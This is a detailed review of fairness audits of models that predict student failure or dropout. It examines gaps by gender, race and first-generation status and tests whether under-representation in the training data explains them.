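In Lee and Kizilcec's data, the model served men worse than women by most of the usual measures. Among students who reached the median grade, it wrongly flagged 25% of men and 14% of women. Its accuracy was 69% for men and 76% for women. But it correctly flagged 59% of the men who fell below the median and only 50% of the women. About 60% of flagged students got less than the median grade, among both men and women.

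The model is therefore worse for men if a flag keeps students out of a course, and worse for women if a flag brings tutoring. Because 38% of men and 30% of women failed, even a sound model would produce gaps in these directions, as in the physics course.

Anderson and colleagues also found significantly more false alarms for men with the three linear models, though the gap was less than 2 points. The gap was smaller and not significant with the decision tree and the random forest. None of the models missed significantly more students of one sex. AUC was between 0.79 and 0.82 for both sexes.

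The largest gap that disadvantages women comes from Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues' study of 667 computer engineering students in Europe. Their dropout model had an AUC of 0.78 for men and 0.62 for women. Among students who dropped out, the average risk score was 0.27 for men and 0.16 for women. Dropout rates can't explain these gaps, because they were similar, at 43% for men and 41% for women. The researchers call the model "slightly more accurate for male students" and treat differences of less than 20% as equal, but the AUC for women was just over 20% lower than for men.

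The lower AUC for women looks like the failure one would expect in a course where only 9% of students are women, but the evidence is very thin. If women made up the same share of the 258 test students, there were about 23 of them, of whom perhaps ten dropped out. The 95% interval for their AUC would then run from about 0.4 to 0.85, which includes the men's figure. AUC was lower for women in all four versions of the model that the researchers published before correcting for bias, but they tested every version on the same few women. They had also added artificial examples to the training data to offset the shortage of women, so the result doesn't show how a model trained on the original mix of students would have performed.

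In the same study, the gap in false alarms between women and men depended on the outcome predicted. After calibration, women and men who stayed had almost the same average risk score (0.44 and 0.45). When the researchers instead predicted whether students would either drop out or fail at least four of the twelve first-year subjects, the average score among students who did neither was 0.64 for women and 0.47 for men.

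A German study of schoolchildren also found worse predictions for girls, though the outcome was much less serious than dropping out. Rzepka, Simbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness of In-session Dropout Prediction*, used 181,792 homework sessions on a website for practising spelling and grammar. Their models predicted after each sentence whether the pupil would quit before finishing the assignment. For the first 39 sentences, false-alarm rates for girls and boys differed by 5 percentage points or less. From the fortieth sentence, the rate was 8 to 16 points higher for girls, and AUC was mostly lower for them.

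An assignment starts with ten sentences and grows only when the pupil makes mistakes, so these late results come from pupils who had made many mistakes, and little can be inferred from them about the ordinary user. They show that a gap can appear within one group of users as the group narrows, even when the model and the website stay the same.

### First-generation students

Very few audits report on first-generation students separately, often because the data are missing. McConvey and colleagues had 168,550 records but knew the first-generation status of only 47% of the students, so they left it out of their fairness analysis. Other researchers had the information but did not use it to check the results. Lee and Kizilcec gave their model each student's first-generation status but compared groups only by race and gender. Gándara and colleagues included parents' education among their predictors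 but compared only racial groups.

The physics studies are the main exception. Their model performed almost the same for first-generation students as for other students, but the test data included 45 first-generation students who failed, so the true recall gap could have been as large as about 15 points in either direction.

The German homework study is the next closest, because it compared children who had at least one parent who finished high school with children who had none. That threshold is much lower than the four-year degree in the American definition of first-generation students. The data on parents' education came from a voluntary survey that only 2,749 users answered.

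For most of a session, the models' false-alarm rates for children of more- and less-educated parents were within 5 points of each other. In the last stretch, from sentence 50 to 60, the rate was 11 to 13 points higher for children of less-educated parents, and AUC was about 0.06 lower for them. Rzepka and colleagues also measured family background by the number of books at home, and found the opposite pattern. Throughout the session, the false-alarm rate was 7 to 21 points lower for children with fewer than ten books than for children with more than a hundred. Researchers who had collected only one of these measures would have reached a confident conclusion about disadvantaged children that depended on which measure they chose.

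A Japanese study is sometimes useful as evidence about disadvantaged students, but it needs care because of how it defines them. Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, predicted which of 2,457 new students at a private university would have a first-term GPA below 2.0. The university did not record race, family income or first-generation status. Instead, the researchers made up an "at-risk" group of 315 students who met at least two of these conditions:

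- being male
- studying in one particular department with low grades
- having been admitted for athletic or cultural achievement
- coming from a low-ranked high school

In this group, 42% of students had a GPA below 2.0, compared with 16% of other students. The group includes any man from a low-ranked school, whatever his parents' education, but usually not a first-generation woman from a good school. The study therefore tests whether a model works for students with several known risk factors. It does not test whether the model works for first-generation students as a whole, and it is even further from testing this for women.

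Which group had the higher AUC depended on the algorithm. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.71 for the risk-factor group and 0.75 for the others, and XGBoost had 0.70 and 0.73. The random forest ranked students in the risk-factor group more accurately, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.67 for the others.

Yanagiura and colleagues conclude that the model is less predictive for at-risk students. They trust the logistic regression more than the random forest because the random forest's risk scores were poorly calibrated. Poor calibration is a weak reason to dismiss an AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A better reason is that the random forest ranked the other 87% of students much less well than the logistic regression did, which is mainly why its AUC gap between the two groups is reversed.

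The published standard errors, of about 0.01, also understate the uncertainty in these gaps because they come from 100 repeated tests on the same students. Those of DeVore and colleagues have the same fault. The usual formula for the standard error of an AUC, applied to the number of students in each group, gives an interval of about −0.11 to +0.03 for the logistic regression gap. The interval for the random forest's gap, which is in the other direction, only just excludes zero.

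Among students with low risk scores from the logistic regression, those in the risk-factor group got low grades more often than their scores implied, so an adviser who relied on the scores would miss some of them. Adding 33 scores from a test of skills such as teamwork and coping with stress slightly raised the logistic regression's AUC for both groups but hardly changed this miscalibration.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

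Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025), in *Balancing Act*, used data on 215 high school students from seven Indiana schools to try to identify who would score below 3 on the Advanced Placement statistics exam, the usual minimum for college credit. They trained four models at each of three points: with background information only, after the first online review assignment, and after the second. They compared White and Asian students with everyone else using the original mix of students, before trying any corrections.

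After the first assignment, the average gaps in the share flagged, error rates and precision were all below 0.20, the researchers' limit for acceptable fairness. They recommend this as the best time to identify at-risk students. But only 11.6% of the students were neither White nor Asian, and the test set used a quarter of the data, so it included only about six such students. The published averages imply that about a third of all students scored below 3. If the same was true of these six, two of them scored below 3, and any one model's recall for the group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

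The models were also weak. Their average accuracy after the first assignment was 65%, slightly below the 67% achieved by predicting that every student would pass, and they identified only 32% of the students who did not pass. A fairness score for such a model means little, even with a larger test set. Cheng and colleagues report the gaps as absolute values, so readers can't tell whether minority students got better or worse predictions.

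The newer evidence on gender agrees with most of the earlier evidence but doesn't strengthen it much. Choi and colleagues' 2026 model missed a slightly larger share of the women who dropped out than of the men who did, but the difference could have been due to chance. There is little to compare on race, because Cheng and colleagues don't report which way any racial difference ran, and McConvey and colleagues compared students only by age, gender and residency.

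Some researchers now use language models to predict student outcomes. *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of doing this for an online course. Smaller models fine-tuned on past students' records did better than any of the large language models, the best of which was GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt. The comparison used accuracy and F1, which cannot show whether the predictions were equally good for every group.

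Most fairness audits of language models test whether a model's judgment changes when only the student's label changes. For *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 short descriptions of school students and gave each one to six language models under 15 labels, such as "a student", "a low-income student" or "a Hispanic male student". The models answered multiple-choice questions as a school counsellor would, including how likely the student was to succeed. Each answer was converted to a score from 1 to 4.

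Family income made the most difference. When the description contained only the label, the models scored low-income students 0.59 points lower than "a student" in graduation planning, and affluent students 0.39 points higher. Racial labels had mixed effects. Compared with the unlabelled student, the models rated African American female students 0.37 points higher in college counselling, but rated Hispanic male students lower for gifted programmes and extracurricular activities.

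Students labelled "first-generation" got slightly higher scores overall. But the researchers list this label under immigration background, next to "immigrant family", and a language model may well have taken it to mean the child of immigrants rather than the first in a family to attend college. The result is therefore poor evidence about first-generation students in the usual sense.

The average effect of a label fell from 0.19 points with vague descriptions to 0.07 when the description gave figures such as GPA and attendance. This is mildly reassuring for at-risk prediction, where a model normally has a student's grades.

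Because the students in Adamczyk and colleagues' audit were invented, there were no real results to check the scores against, and the audit could not measure recall, false-alarm rate or calibration for any group. A language model could give the same scores whatever the demographic label and still miss more of the women who fail than of the men, if the records it is given are less informative about women. Its scores could also change with a label in a way that makes them more accurate. To find out whether either happens, an auditor would have to run the model on past students' records and compare its predictions with their results, as for a random forest.

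### Which gaps recur

The table sets the findings side by side, including those from the physics courses and from Bird and colleagues' study of Virginia's community colleges.

| Possible finding | Minority students, compared with White students or with all others | Women, compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| More false alarms | Yes in the national data, course grades, physics and Virginia. At the southern university, only for Hispanic students and only with two of five models | Fewer in course grades, physics and three of five models at the southern university. More for girls late in German homework sessions |
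| Lower recall | No. Higher in the national data, course grades, physics and Virginia | Lower in course grades, in physics and in Choi and colleagues' data, though the last two gaps are uncertain for dropout or a D or F |
| Lower AUC | Slightly lower for Black students in Virginia, but not for Black or Hispanic students at the southern university | Much lower in European computer engineering, on about 23 women. About equal at the southern university |
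| Lower accuracy | Lower in course grades and physics, but not in the national data | Higher in course grades and physics |

More false alarms for minority students is the best-supported finding. It usually comes with higher recall, as it should when a group fails more often and the college uses one threshold. The common summary leaves out this second half, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the models overlook minority students who need help. The audits that measured recall mostly found the opposite. (Recall can be higher than for White students and still be too low, as the calibration results from Virginia show.)

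Lower AUC would be better evidence that a model works less well for a group, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, but this finding also varies the most between studies. In Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues' data, AUC for predicting dropout was higher for foreign students than for nationals before calibration (0.82 versus 0.77) and lower afterwards (0.69 versus 0.76). AUC for predicting dropout or failed subjects was lower for foreign students both before and after calibration. Some of these differences are surely noise, because the test data included perhaps 30 foreign students.

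The choice of algorithm affects fairness even in large datasets. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024), which predicted who would complete a Danish college programme, found that one kind of neural network was fairer by sex and socioeconomic status than the other models. At the southern university, results were consistent across models for White students but not for men or Hispanic students. An audit of one algorithm is therefore weak evidence about another, even one trained on the same records, so a college that changes its model needs to repeat the test.

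A group's size is a poor guide to whether it gets worse predictions. White students were the largest group at the southern university, and the models missed more of them than of anyone else. In Rzepka and colleagues' figures for the end of a session, the false-alarm gap between girls and boys was larger than the gap by parents' education. This conflicts with their suggestion that gaps were smallest for gender, which was fairly balanced, and larger for characteristics that split students less evenly.

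The southern university had 2,092 Black and 2,091 Asian students, so the models had almost the same number of examples of each. With logistic regression, AUC was 0.83 for Black students and 0.77 for Asian students. The difference is barely statistically significant, but if it is real, the number of examples cannot explain it.

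## How a shortage of examples can make predictions worse for a group

The usual explanation for poor predictions about women or minority students, called the under-representation hypothesis, is that the model learned from too few of them. A small share of the training data makes predictions worse for a group only if the group's records relate to its results differently from the majority's and the model cannot learn the difference.

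### Why the majority dominates a pooled model

A college that fits one model to all its students tries to minimize the average error over the training data. As with overall accuracy, each group's weight in that average is its share of the students, and URM students make up only about 5% of students in the physics data.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners' work, shows how a shortage of examples affects models trained in many small steps. Each step slightly reduces the average error, and each group influences the step in proportion to its share of the sample. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved in *When majority rules, minority loses* that if the minority's part of the total error is small enough, a model trained on everybody ends up close to one trained on the majority alone. For an image classifier whose minority made up 3% of the data, the two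 models' parameters differed by only 0.6%. Getting from the majority-only model to the full one still took another 469 passes through the data, so a researcher who stopped early could easily have missed the minority's patterns.

A random forest works differently, but group size also affects its predictions. The first splits in each tree suit the majority because it contains most of the students. Deeper splits can still capture patterns among minority students if enough of them remain in that branch.

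A shortage of examples from one group does no harm if the same records indicate the same risk in both groups. For example, if a woman with a homework average of 60% is at the same risk as a man with that average, a model fitted almost entirely to men will predict women's outcomes just as well.

Differences between groups seem to be common in other data. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) measured how much a single variable, such as age or education, could improve income predictions for two groups of workers in each US state, divided by sex or race. Over 400 comparisons, the improvement for one group ranged from 0.04 to 3.48 times that for the other, with a median of 0.80. Some of the extreme ratios may be due to chance, since a few states have very few non-White workers.

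A model trained on all students together can fit the majority better than smaller groups even if a trait such as preparation affects everyone's outcomes in the same way. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that this can happen when student records measure the trait with random error.

### A worked example

Suppose 88% of 900 majority students and 80% of 100 minority students pass a course. The model has no other information, so it can only estimate a chance of passing.

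| Method | Estimate for majority | Error (points) | Estimate for minority | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled estimate | 87.2% | 0.8 | 87.2% | 7.2 |
| One estimate, groups weighted equally | 84% | 4 | 84% | 4 |
| A separate estimate for each group | About 88% | About 1, from sampling | About 80% | About 4, from sampling |

The pooled estimate is the average over all 1,000 students, 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 80% = 87.2%. It is nearly right for the majority but overstates the minority's chance of passing by 7.2 percentage points.

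Equal weighting makes the two groups' errors equal by moving error from one group to the other, but the average error per student rises from 1.4 to 4 points. No weighting can make the estimate right for both groups as long as the model must give them the same one.

Separate estimates solve that problem and create another. An estimate from 100 students varies from one class to the next, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. That is better than being wrong by 7.2 points. With fewer students the standard error grows, and at about 31 students it reaches 7.2 points. Below that number, the group is better off with the pooled estimate, although it is wrong in a known direction. (This assumes that the pooled estimate has no sampling error of its own. Including that error lowers the break-even point to about 29 students, if the groups stay in the same proportion.)

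The training half of the physics data has about 194 URM students, of whom 16% got a D or F, compared with 12% of all students. The failure rate for all students would be wrong for URM students by about 4 points, while a rate estimated from URM students alone would have a standard error of 2.6 points, so the separate rate is better. But a useful model has to estimate how risk varies with GPA, test scores and a dozen other variables. Dividing the URM students into just five equal bands by GPA would leave about 39 in each, and the standard error for each band would be about 6 points.

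Many models fall between full pooling and full separation. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, worked out the case of a linear model in which every variable has the same effect in both groups, but each group has its own starting level. If the model includes the group label, it can learn the shared effects from everyone and needs the group's own students only to find that level. The squared error for group g is then roughly

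σ² × (1 + 1/n_g + a term that shrinks with the total number of students),

where σ² is the unpredictable part of the outcome and n_g is the number of students in the group. With 100 students, the shortage adds about 1% to the squared error, and with 31 it adds about 3%. A shortage is far more serious when the variables themselves have different effects in each group, because the model then has to learn each effect from the group's own students.

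Including group labels as predictors, as the physics models did, can also make predictions worse for a small group. In two of their datasets, Rolf and colleagues found that predictions for a group with a very small share of the training data tended to get worse by more when the model used the label. They think the model was then learning group-specific patterns from too few examples.

### Splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise

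Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's expected error into three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the available variables. Two students with identical records may get different results because one of them falls ill.
- **Bias** is the error of the model's typical prediction compared with that best possible prediction. (This is a statistical term and does not imply prejudice.)
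- **Variance** is the error that arises because the model would have come out differently with a different sample of training students.

The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each part:

gap = | (noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁) |.

Training on more students reduces variance, using a more flexible model reduces bias, and only better predictors reduce noise. Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between groups, no model can have a gap of zero without more information or additional bias or variance. Group differences in bias, variance and noise can also cancel out, so a model with no gap may still be less accurate than it could be for one or both groups.

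The worked example shows how large each part can be. The next table uses squared error, with a pass coded as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Method | Noise, minority | Bias, minority | Variance, minority | Total, minority | Total, majority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled estimate | 0.1600 | 0.0052 | 0.0001 | 0.1653 | 0.1058 | 0.0595 |
| Groups weighted equally | 0.1600 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.1620 | 0.1076 | 0.0544 |
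| Separate estimates | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.1616 | 0.1057 | 0.0559 |

With the pooled estimate, noise accounts for about 91% of the gap. The minority's results are harder to predict because a pass rate of 80% leaves more uncertainty than one of 88%, and adding more students would not change that. Equal weighting gives the smallest gap, but separate estimates give both groups a lower error, so an evaluator who looked only at the gap would choose the wrong method.

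The pooled estimate's small bias can still change the decision about a student near the threshold. A 7-point error in estimated risk is enough to move many students across the threshold, even if it barely changes the average squared error.

Variance is the easiest part to measure. A researcher retrains the model on many resamples of the training data and sees how much each student's prediction changes. Bias and noise are much harder to estimate because nobody knows what the best possible prediction would be, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also points out. But two models trained on the same variables have the same noise, so a researcher can at least compare them to see which has more bias.

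### Reading a group's learning curve

A learning curve plots error against the number of training examples. For many algorithms it roughly follows

error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of examples, α and β describe how far and how fast the error falls, and δ is the floor it approaches. Variance shrinks as n grows, so the floor consists of noise and any bias that more data can't remove. A group whose curve is still falling would benefit from more examples. A group whose curve has levelled off above the majority's needs a different model or better predictors.

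Chen and colleagues drew such curves for a random forest that predicted from US census records who earned more than $50,000 a year. Trained on all the data, the forest missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. That gap had shrunk by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the fitted curve suggested it would settle at about 4 points even with unlimited data. Among people who earned less, the forest wrongly predicted high earnings for 3% of women and 11% of men, and the curve implied that more data would not shrink this gap of about 8 points.

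A model that predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes had the lowest error for Hispanic patients out of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 71%. In a third dataset, of book reviews, the curves suggested that more reviews of women's books could remove the gap in error between male and female authors.

Learning curves are harder to interpret for a pooled model than this suggests, because adding minority students changes both the amount of information about the group and its weight. In the worked example, ten times as many students in the same proportions would leave the pooled estimate wrong by 7.2 points for the minority. Increasing only the minority to 900 would reduce that error to 4 points. To tell the two effects apart, a researcher needs more than one curve:

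| Change | The group's error should fall if the cause is |
|---|---|
| More students from every group, in the same proportions | Variance |
| More of the group's students in place of majority students | Variance, or bias from the group's low weight |
| Extra weight on the group's existing students | Bias from the group's low weight |
| A more flexible model | Bias |
| A new predictor | Noise |

DeVore and colleagues' learning curve for the physics model covers only the training set as a whole, so it can't separate these causes for a small group. A curve for one small group should plot the squared error of the risk scores rather than recall, because recall ignores students who passed.

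### How group size and total size combine

Rolf and colleagues extended the learning curve to include both the group's own number of examples, n_g, and the total, n:

error for group g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g.

The first term is the error that only more examples from the group can reduce, the second is the error that more examples from any student can reduce, and δ_g is the error that remains however much data there is. σ_g² measures how much the group's own examples matter, not noise. If each group has a separate model, τ_g is zero and other students' records don't help. If group membership is irrelevant to the outcome and the model treats it that way, σ_g is zero and only the total number of examples matters. The under-representation hypothesis holds only if σ_g is large enough, and n_g small enough, for the first term to add substantially to the group's error.

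Using this relation, they calculated the mix of training data that gives the lowest average error for the whole population. If γ_g is the group's share of the population, its best share of the training data is proportional to (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). Suppose a minority makes up 10% of students, σ_g is the same for both groups and p is 1. The minority should then be 25% of the training data, even though the aim is only to minimise average error, because the majority already has so many examples that one more reduces its error very little. If the curve is much flatter, with p at 0.1, the best share is only about 12%.

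Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, give a more detailed theory for a single linear model used for two groups. They separate a group's share of the sample, which determines how much the model can learn about it, from the weight the designer gives its errors. A researcher can collect more records from women without giving their errors more weight, or the reverse. The best sample depends on how different the groups are. If each variable has about the same effect in both, the researcher should collect more from the group whose errors have more weight and whose records vary more. If the effects are very different, and nothing else is known about how the groups' records are distributed, the two samples should be closer to equal. They also found that a shortage of data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so overall accuracy may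 fall only a little while accuracy for one group falls more.

A college has limited use for these formulas because it can't enrol more women to improve a model. It can add older records or records from other campuses, but those may reflect different teaching and grading. Rolf and colleagues found this problem in skin images collected by several studies. Leaving one large study out of the training data raised AUC for the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. Their formula can't represent this because it assumes that additional examples never make predictions worse.

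### Why facial images are an imperfect guide

The idea that missing examples cause unequal errors became widely known through facial analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two widely used collections of face images.

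The study audited finished products without retraining them, so it could not prove that a shortage of examples caused the errors. The companies' response makes that explanation more plausible. Rolf and colleagues report that companies collected more images of the groups their programs had failed on, and that this often raised overall accuracy as well.

Student records differ from photographs of faces in two relevant ways. A clear photograph usually contains enough information for a person to give the expected answer, so there is little noise, and an error rate of 35% must come mostly from bias or variance. A student's record in week 1 leaves out most of what will decide the grade, so much of the error is noise. An image classifier also has to learn what a face looks like from thousands of pixels, and examples of one skin tone may teach it little about another, whereas the physics model has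 fourteen variables, and a low GPA tends to predict a lower grade in any group.

Rolf and colleagues found a similar contrast. When they classified photographs of animals and vehicles, the change in a group's error depended almost entirely on how many examples of that group they had. In their three datasets without images, which covered book reviews, incomes and online-course students, they judged that the total number of examples mattered more once each group had a minimum number, which was only 50 for incomes and students. They caution that very different parameter values would fit the data about equally well.

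### Recent experiments on group shares

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested whether having fewer training examples from a group makes predictions worse for that group. They used five datasets of ordinary records, covering income, employment, credit, reoffending and local crime rates. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept it in the test data. They compared how often a logistic regression correctly identified people with the favourable outcome in each group.

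Removing 80% of the group's examples hardly changed the gap in any dataset. Removing all of them clearly widened it in only one of six comparisons, between women and men in the income data, where it rose from 8 to 21 points. Between married and unmarried people in the same data, the gap shrank from 36 to 29 points. The model had apparently learned most of the patterns it used from the other group's examples.

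This is strong evidence against a general rule that groups with few examples get worse predictions, but weaker evidence about very small groups. The income data is so large that removing 80% of the women still left well over a thousand to learn from. The credit data is much smaller, but its gap varied by about 13 points between repetitions, enough to hide a substantial effect. In the income data, wrongly labelling 20% of high-earning women as low earners did as much damage as removing every woman, which suggests that wrongly recorded outcomes can matter more than missing people.

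Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, took models that had already had some training and trained them further on images and text, varying a group's share of the additional data from 0 to 100% while holding the total constant. For some groups, such as older patients in chest X-rays, performance was the same whether the additional data contained only that group or none of it. In a set of skin images from several sources, accuracy for one source was almost 10% lower when the model had trained on none of its images. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor poor initial performance predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share.

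How distinctly the model represented the two groups internally did help to predict the effect of a shortage. Alloula and colleagues argue that if the model represents the groups almost identically, whatever it learns from one also applies to the other. They proved this for the simple case in which only the last layer of the model changes.

Ceccon and colleagues' results are consistent with this idea, though they did not set out to test it. They measured how well the other variables predict group membership. In the employment and reoffending data, the variables predicted race only weakly (an AUC of just under 0.7), and removing the group made no difference. In the income data, the variables predicted gender very well (0.93), and this was the only case where removing the group clearly did harm. In the crime data, the variables predicted race even better (0.98), but removing the group did not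 widen the gap. A shortage therefore seems to do harm only when the groups are distinct and the outcome also depends on the variables differently in each group.

### What the hypothesis predicts for student data

If a shortage of examples causes the gaps in a student-outcome model, the following should hold:

- **The errors should lean towards the majority.** A pooled model that cannot learn a group's own failure rate should underestimate risk in a group that fails more often and overestimate it in a group that fails less often. The physics figures hint at the reverse for both URM students and women, though chance could explain that.
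- **The gap should shrink where the group is large.** The second university in the physics study offers such a comparison, although differences in the groups' failure rates or records could keep a gap open there too.
- **A separate model should help a group with enough students.** If women's records relate to their grades differently from men's, a model trained only on women should eventually predict their results better than the pooled model does. If it never does, there was probably little difference to learn.
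- **Men should do as badly with equally few examples.** A researcher can train one model on all the women and another on the same number of randomly chosen men. If the model for men still predicts better, numbers alone can't explain the gap.
- **Changing the mix should change the predictions.** If a researcher replaces men with women in the training data and keeps the total constant, predictions for women should improve, and those for men should stay the same or get slightly worse. The test data must keep its original mix, or the scores will change simply because the students being tested are different.

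## Testing whether under-representation causes the gaps

Researchers can test whether under-representation causes the gaps by varying the number of students from a group in the training data, or the group's share of that data, and checking whether predictions for the group improve. The table uses women in a physics course as an example.

| Test | What the researcher does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
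|---|---|---|---|
| Undersample the majority | Drops men at random until there are as many men as women | Whether women had too little weight | Whether there were too few women, since the model still learns from the same ones |
| Over-represent the group | Gives women extra weight, copies their records, or replaces men with additional women | Whether women had too little weight and, if the added women are new, whether there were too few | Whether there were too few women, if the added records are copies |
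| Train on the group alone | Fits a model to women only | Whether women need a model of their own | Whether a change comes from specializing or from using fewer students |
| Compare with a more diverse campus | Repeats the analysis where the group is large | Whether the gaps appear without a shortage | Which of the many differences between the campuses matters |

Copying existing records is the weakest way to add students. DeVore and colleagues copied the records of failing students to correct the outcome imbalance and found this "completely ineffective". They suggest that copies give the model no new cases to learn from.

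### Keeping the training size and the test data fixed

The training half of the physics data has about 635 women and 2,957 men. Dropping men until the groups are equal leaves about 1,270 students, a loss of 65% of the training data. If predictions for women then stay the same, the benefit of women being a larger share of the data may have cancelled out the harm of training on fewer students.

A fair comparison needs a second model trained on 1,270 students in the original proportions, about 225 women and 1,045 men. Both models then have the same amount of data, so a consistent difference between them must come from the mix of women and men. The researcher should repeat the random draw many times, because a single draw of 225 women may be unusual.

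The test data should keep their natural mix of groups and outcomes. Dropping men at random from the test data would not change the expected recall for women, but it would change every score for the class as a whole. Balancing the outcomes would do more damage, because it would also change the precision for women. With a recall of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 13%, their precision is 69% when a third of them fail, but it would be 82% in a test set where half of them failed.

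Researchers also need to split the data into training and test sets before they balance it. If they copy students first, copies of the same student can end up in both sets, and they will be testing the model on students it was trained on.

### Dropping men from the physics data

Zabriskie and colleagues could not tell whether gender had seemed unimportant only because their data included so few women. DeVore and colleagues first checked whether under-representation could make a useful variable seem unimportant. They invented a variable and set it to 1 for a random selection of the students who got an A or B, and to 0 for everyone else. Every student with a 1 had therefore done well, as if randomly chosen students had received a perfectly effective treatment.

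Adding the invented variable improved the model less when one of its two values was rare. This is partly built into the design, since the variable determines the result for more students when more of them have the value 1. But it shows that a variable can look unimportant because few students have one of its values.

The researchers then undersampled the majority for each real variable: gender, minority status, first-generation status and readiness for calculus. Changing the balance between groups made little difference. Adding gender to the model never changed its scores by more than 0.01, no matter how many men they dropped. Gender therefore seems to add little once the model has a student's grades and test scores.

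DeVore and colleagues also found that recall for grades of C, D or F was about 10 points lower for women than for men at every level of undersampling, while accuracy and specificity were higher for women. They concluded that under-representation did not cause the performance gap.

The experiment suggests that women's low weight in the training data is an unlikely cause of the gaps, because their scores hardly changed as their share rose to half. Removing men to balance the data also made the training set smaller, but this probably didn't hide a large benefit. The balanced set would still have contained about 450 students with a C, D or F, and the model's learning curve levelled off at about 100. The experiment cannot show whether the model had seen too few women, because undersampling adds no women to the data.

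The gap's persistence after balancing is also weaker evidence than it appears, because women's lower failure rate could have kept the gap open even if balancing had improved the predictions. The lack of change in women's own scores is better evidence.

A few months later, Yang and colleagues undersampled the majority groups in the same data. Their results on the importance of the demographic variables agree with the February paper, but they report no second test of the performance gap.

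### Training on one group alone

DeVore and colleagues also trained models on each group alone. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from the model trained on everyone and the second from the group's own model. "Cases" are students in the group's half of the training data who had the bad outcome. The last column shows the change in a simple measure of how well a model separates failing from passing students, recall minus the false-alarm rate.

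| Group and outcome | Cases | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Change in separation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM students, D/F | 31 | 46% → 35% | 15% → 12% | 36% → 37% | −8 |
| First-generation students, D/F | 45 | 45% → 37% | 9% → 8% | 40% → 39% | −7 |
| Women, D/F | 60 | 39% → 41% | 4% → 6% | 49% → 41% | 0 |
| URM students, C/D/F | 90 | 78% → 73% | 34% → 34% | 67% → 65% | −5 |
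| Students not ready for calculus, D/F | 145 | 46% → 48% | 14% → 15% | 42% → 39% | +1 |
| Women, C/D/F | 207 | 61% → 66% | 13% → 17% | 69% → 65% | +1 |
| Students not ready for calculus, C/D/F | 442 | 82% → 80% | 45% → 37% | 70% → 70% | +6 |

The five-point rise in recall for women with a C, D or F is weak support for the hypothesis, because training on women alone mostly changed how many of them the model flagged, with little effect on how well it distinguished those with these grades from other women. Among the women in the test half, the separate model would have caught about 137 of the 207 who got these grades instead of 126, but it would also have raised about 73 false alarms instead of 56, and its accuracy was slightly lower. A college could probably get much the same result from the original model by lowering the threshold for women.

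The separate model did worse for URM students with a D or F. Recall fell from 46% to 35%, a difference of about three of the 31 failing students in the test half. Chance could explain the drop, but a model with only 31 failures to learn from would also be expected to do worse. Training without the majority's records seems to have hurt predictions for URM students more than it helped.

The separate models in the table did better where there were more cases. The clearest improvement was for students not ready for calculus. Their separate model raised about 27 fewer false alarms in the test half, but missed about nine more students who got a C, D or F. These students are a large group, and their records may well relate to their grades differently than other students' records do. The differences between rows are small and the groups overlap, but the pattern fits the theory that a separate model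 helps only when a group has enough students.

DeVore and colleagues observe that most of the gaps remained when they trained a model on each group alone, so the large number of majority students in the training data could not be the only cause. That inference is sound, but a model trained on only 31 failing URM students still has too few of them to learn from. DeVore and colleagues did not train and test a model on equally few majority students, which would show how much of the URM model's poor performance small numbers could explain.

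### A campus where minority students are common

Yang and colleagues repeated their analysis at the second university, a Hispanic-serving institution where 186 of the 926 students failed or withdrew. "Low-income" here means that a student qualified for a federal Pell grant.

| Group | Students | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 926 | 74% | 37% | 16% | 37% |
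| Women | 259 | 70% | 40% | 21% | 38% |
| URM students | 396 | 67% | 41% | 24% | 37% |
| First-generation students | 440 | 72% | 45% | 20% | 43% |
| Low-income students | 351 | 72% | 35% | 18% | 36% |

Recall for these groups differed from overall recall by 2 to 8 points, compared with 1 to 5 points at the first university. Yang and colleagues describe the variation as somewhat lower than at the first university, which is true of some scores but not of recall. Gaps remained where the groups were large, so they inferred that low representation had not caused the gaps at the first university.

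The evidence is clearer when each group is compared with the students outside it. The published rates imply that about 26% of URM students at the second university failed, compared with 16% of other students. They also imply that the model wrongly flagged about 11% of non-URM students who passed, about 13 percentage points lower than the rate for URM students who passed (with an interval of roughly 5 to 21). At the first university, where URM students made up only 5% of the class, the gap was about 7 points.

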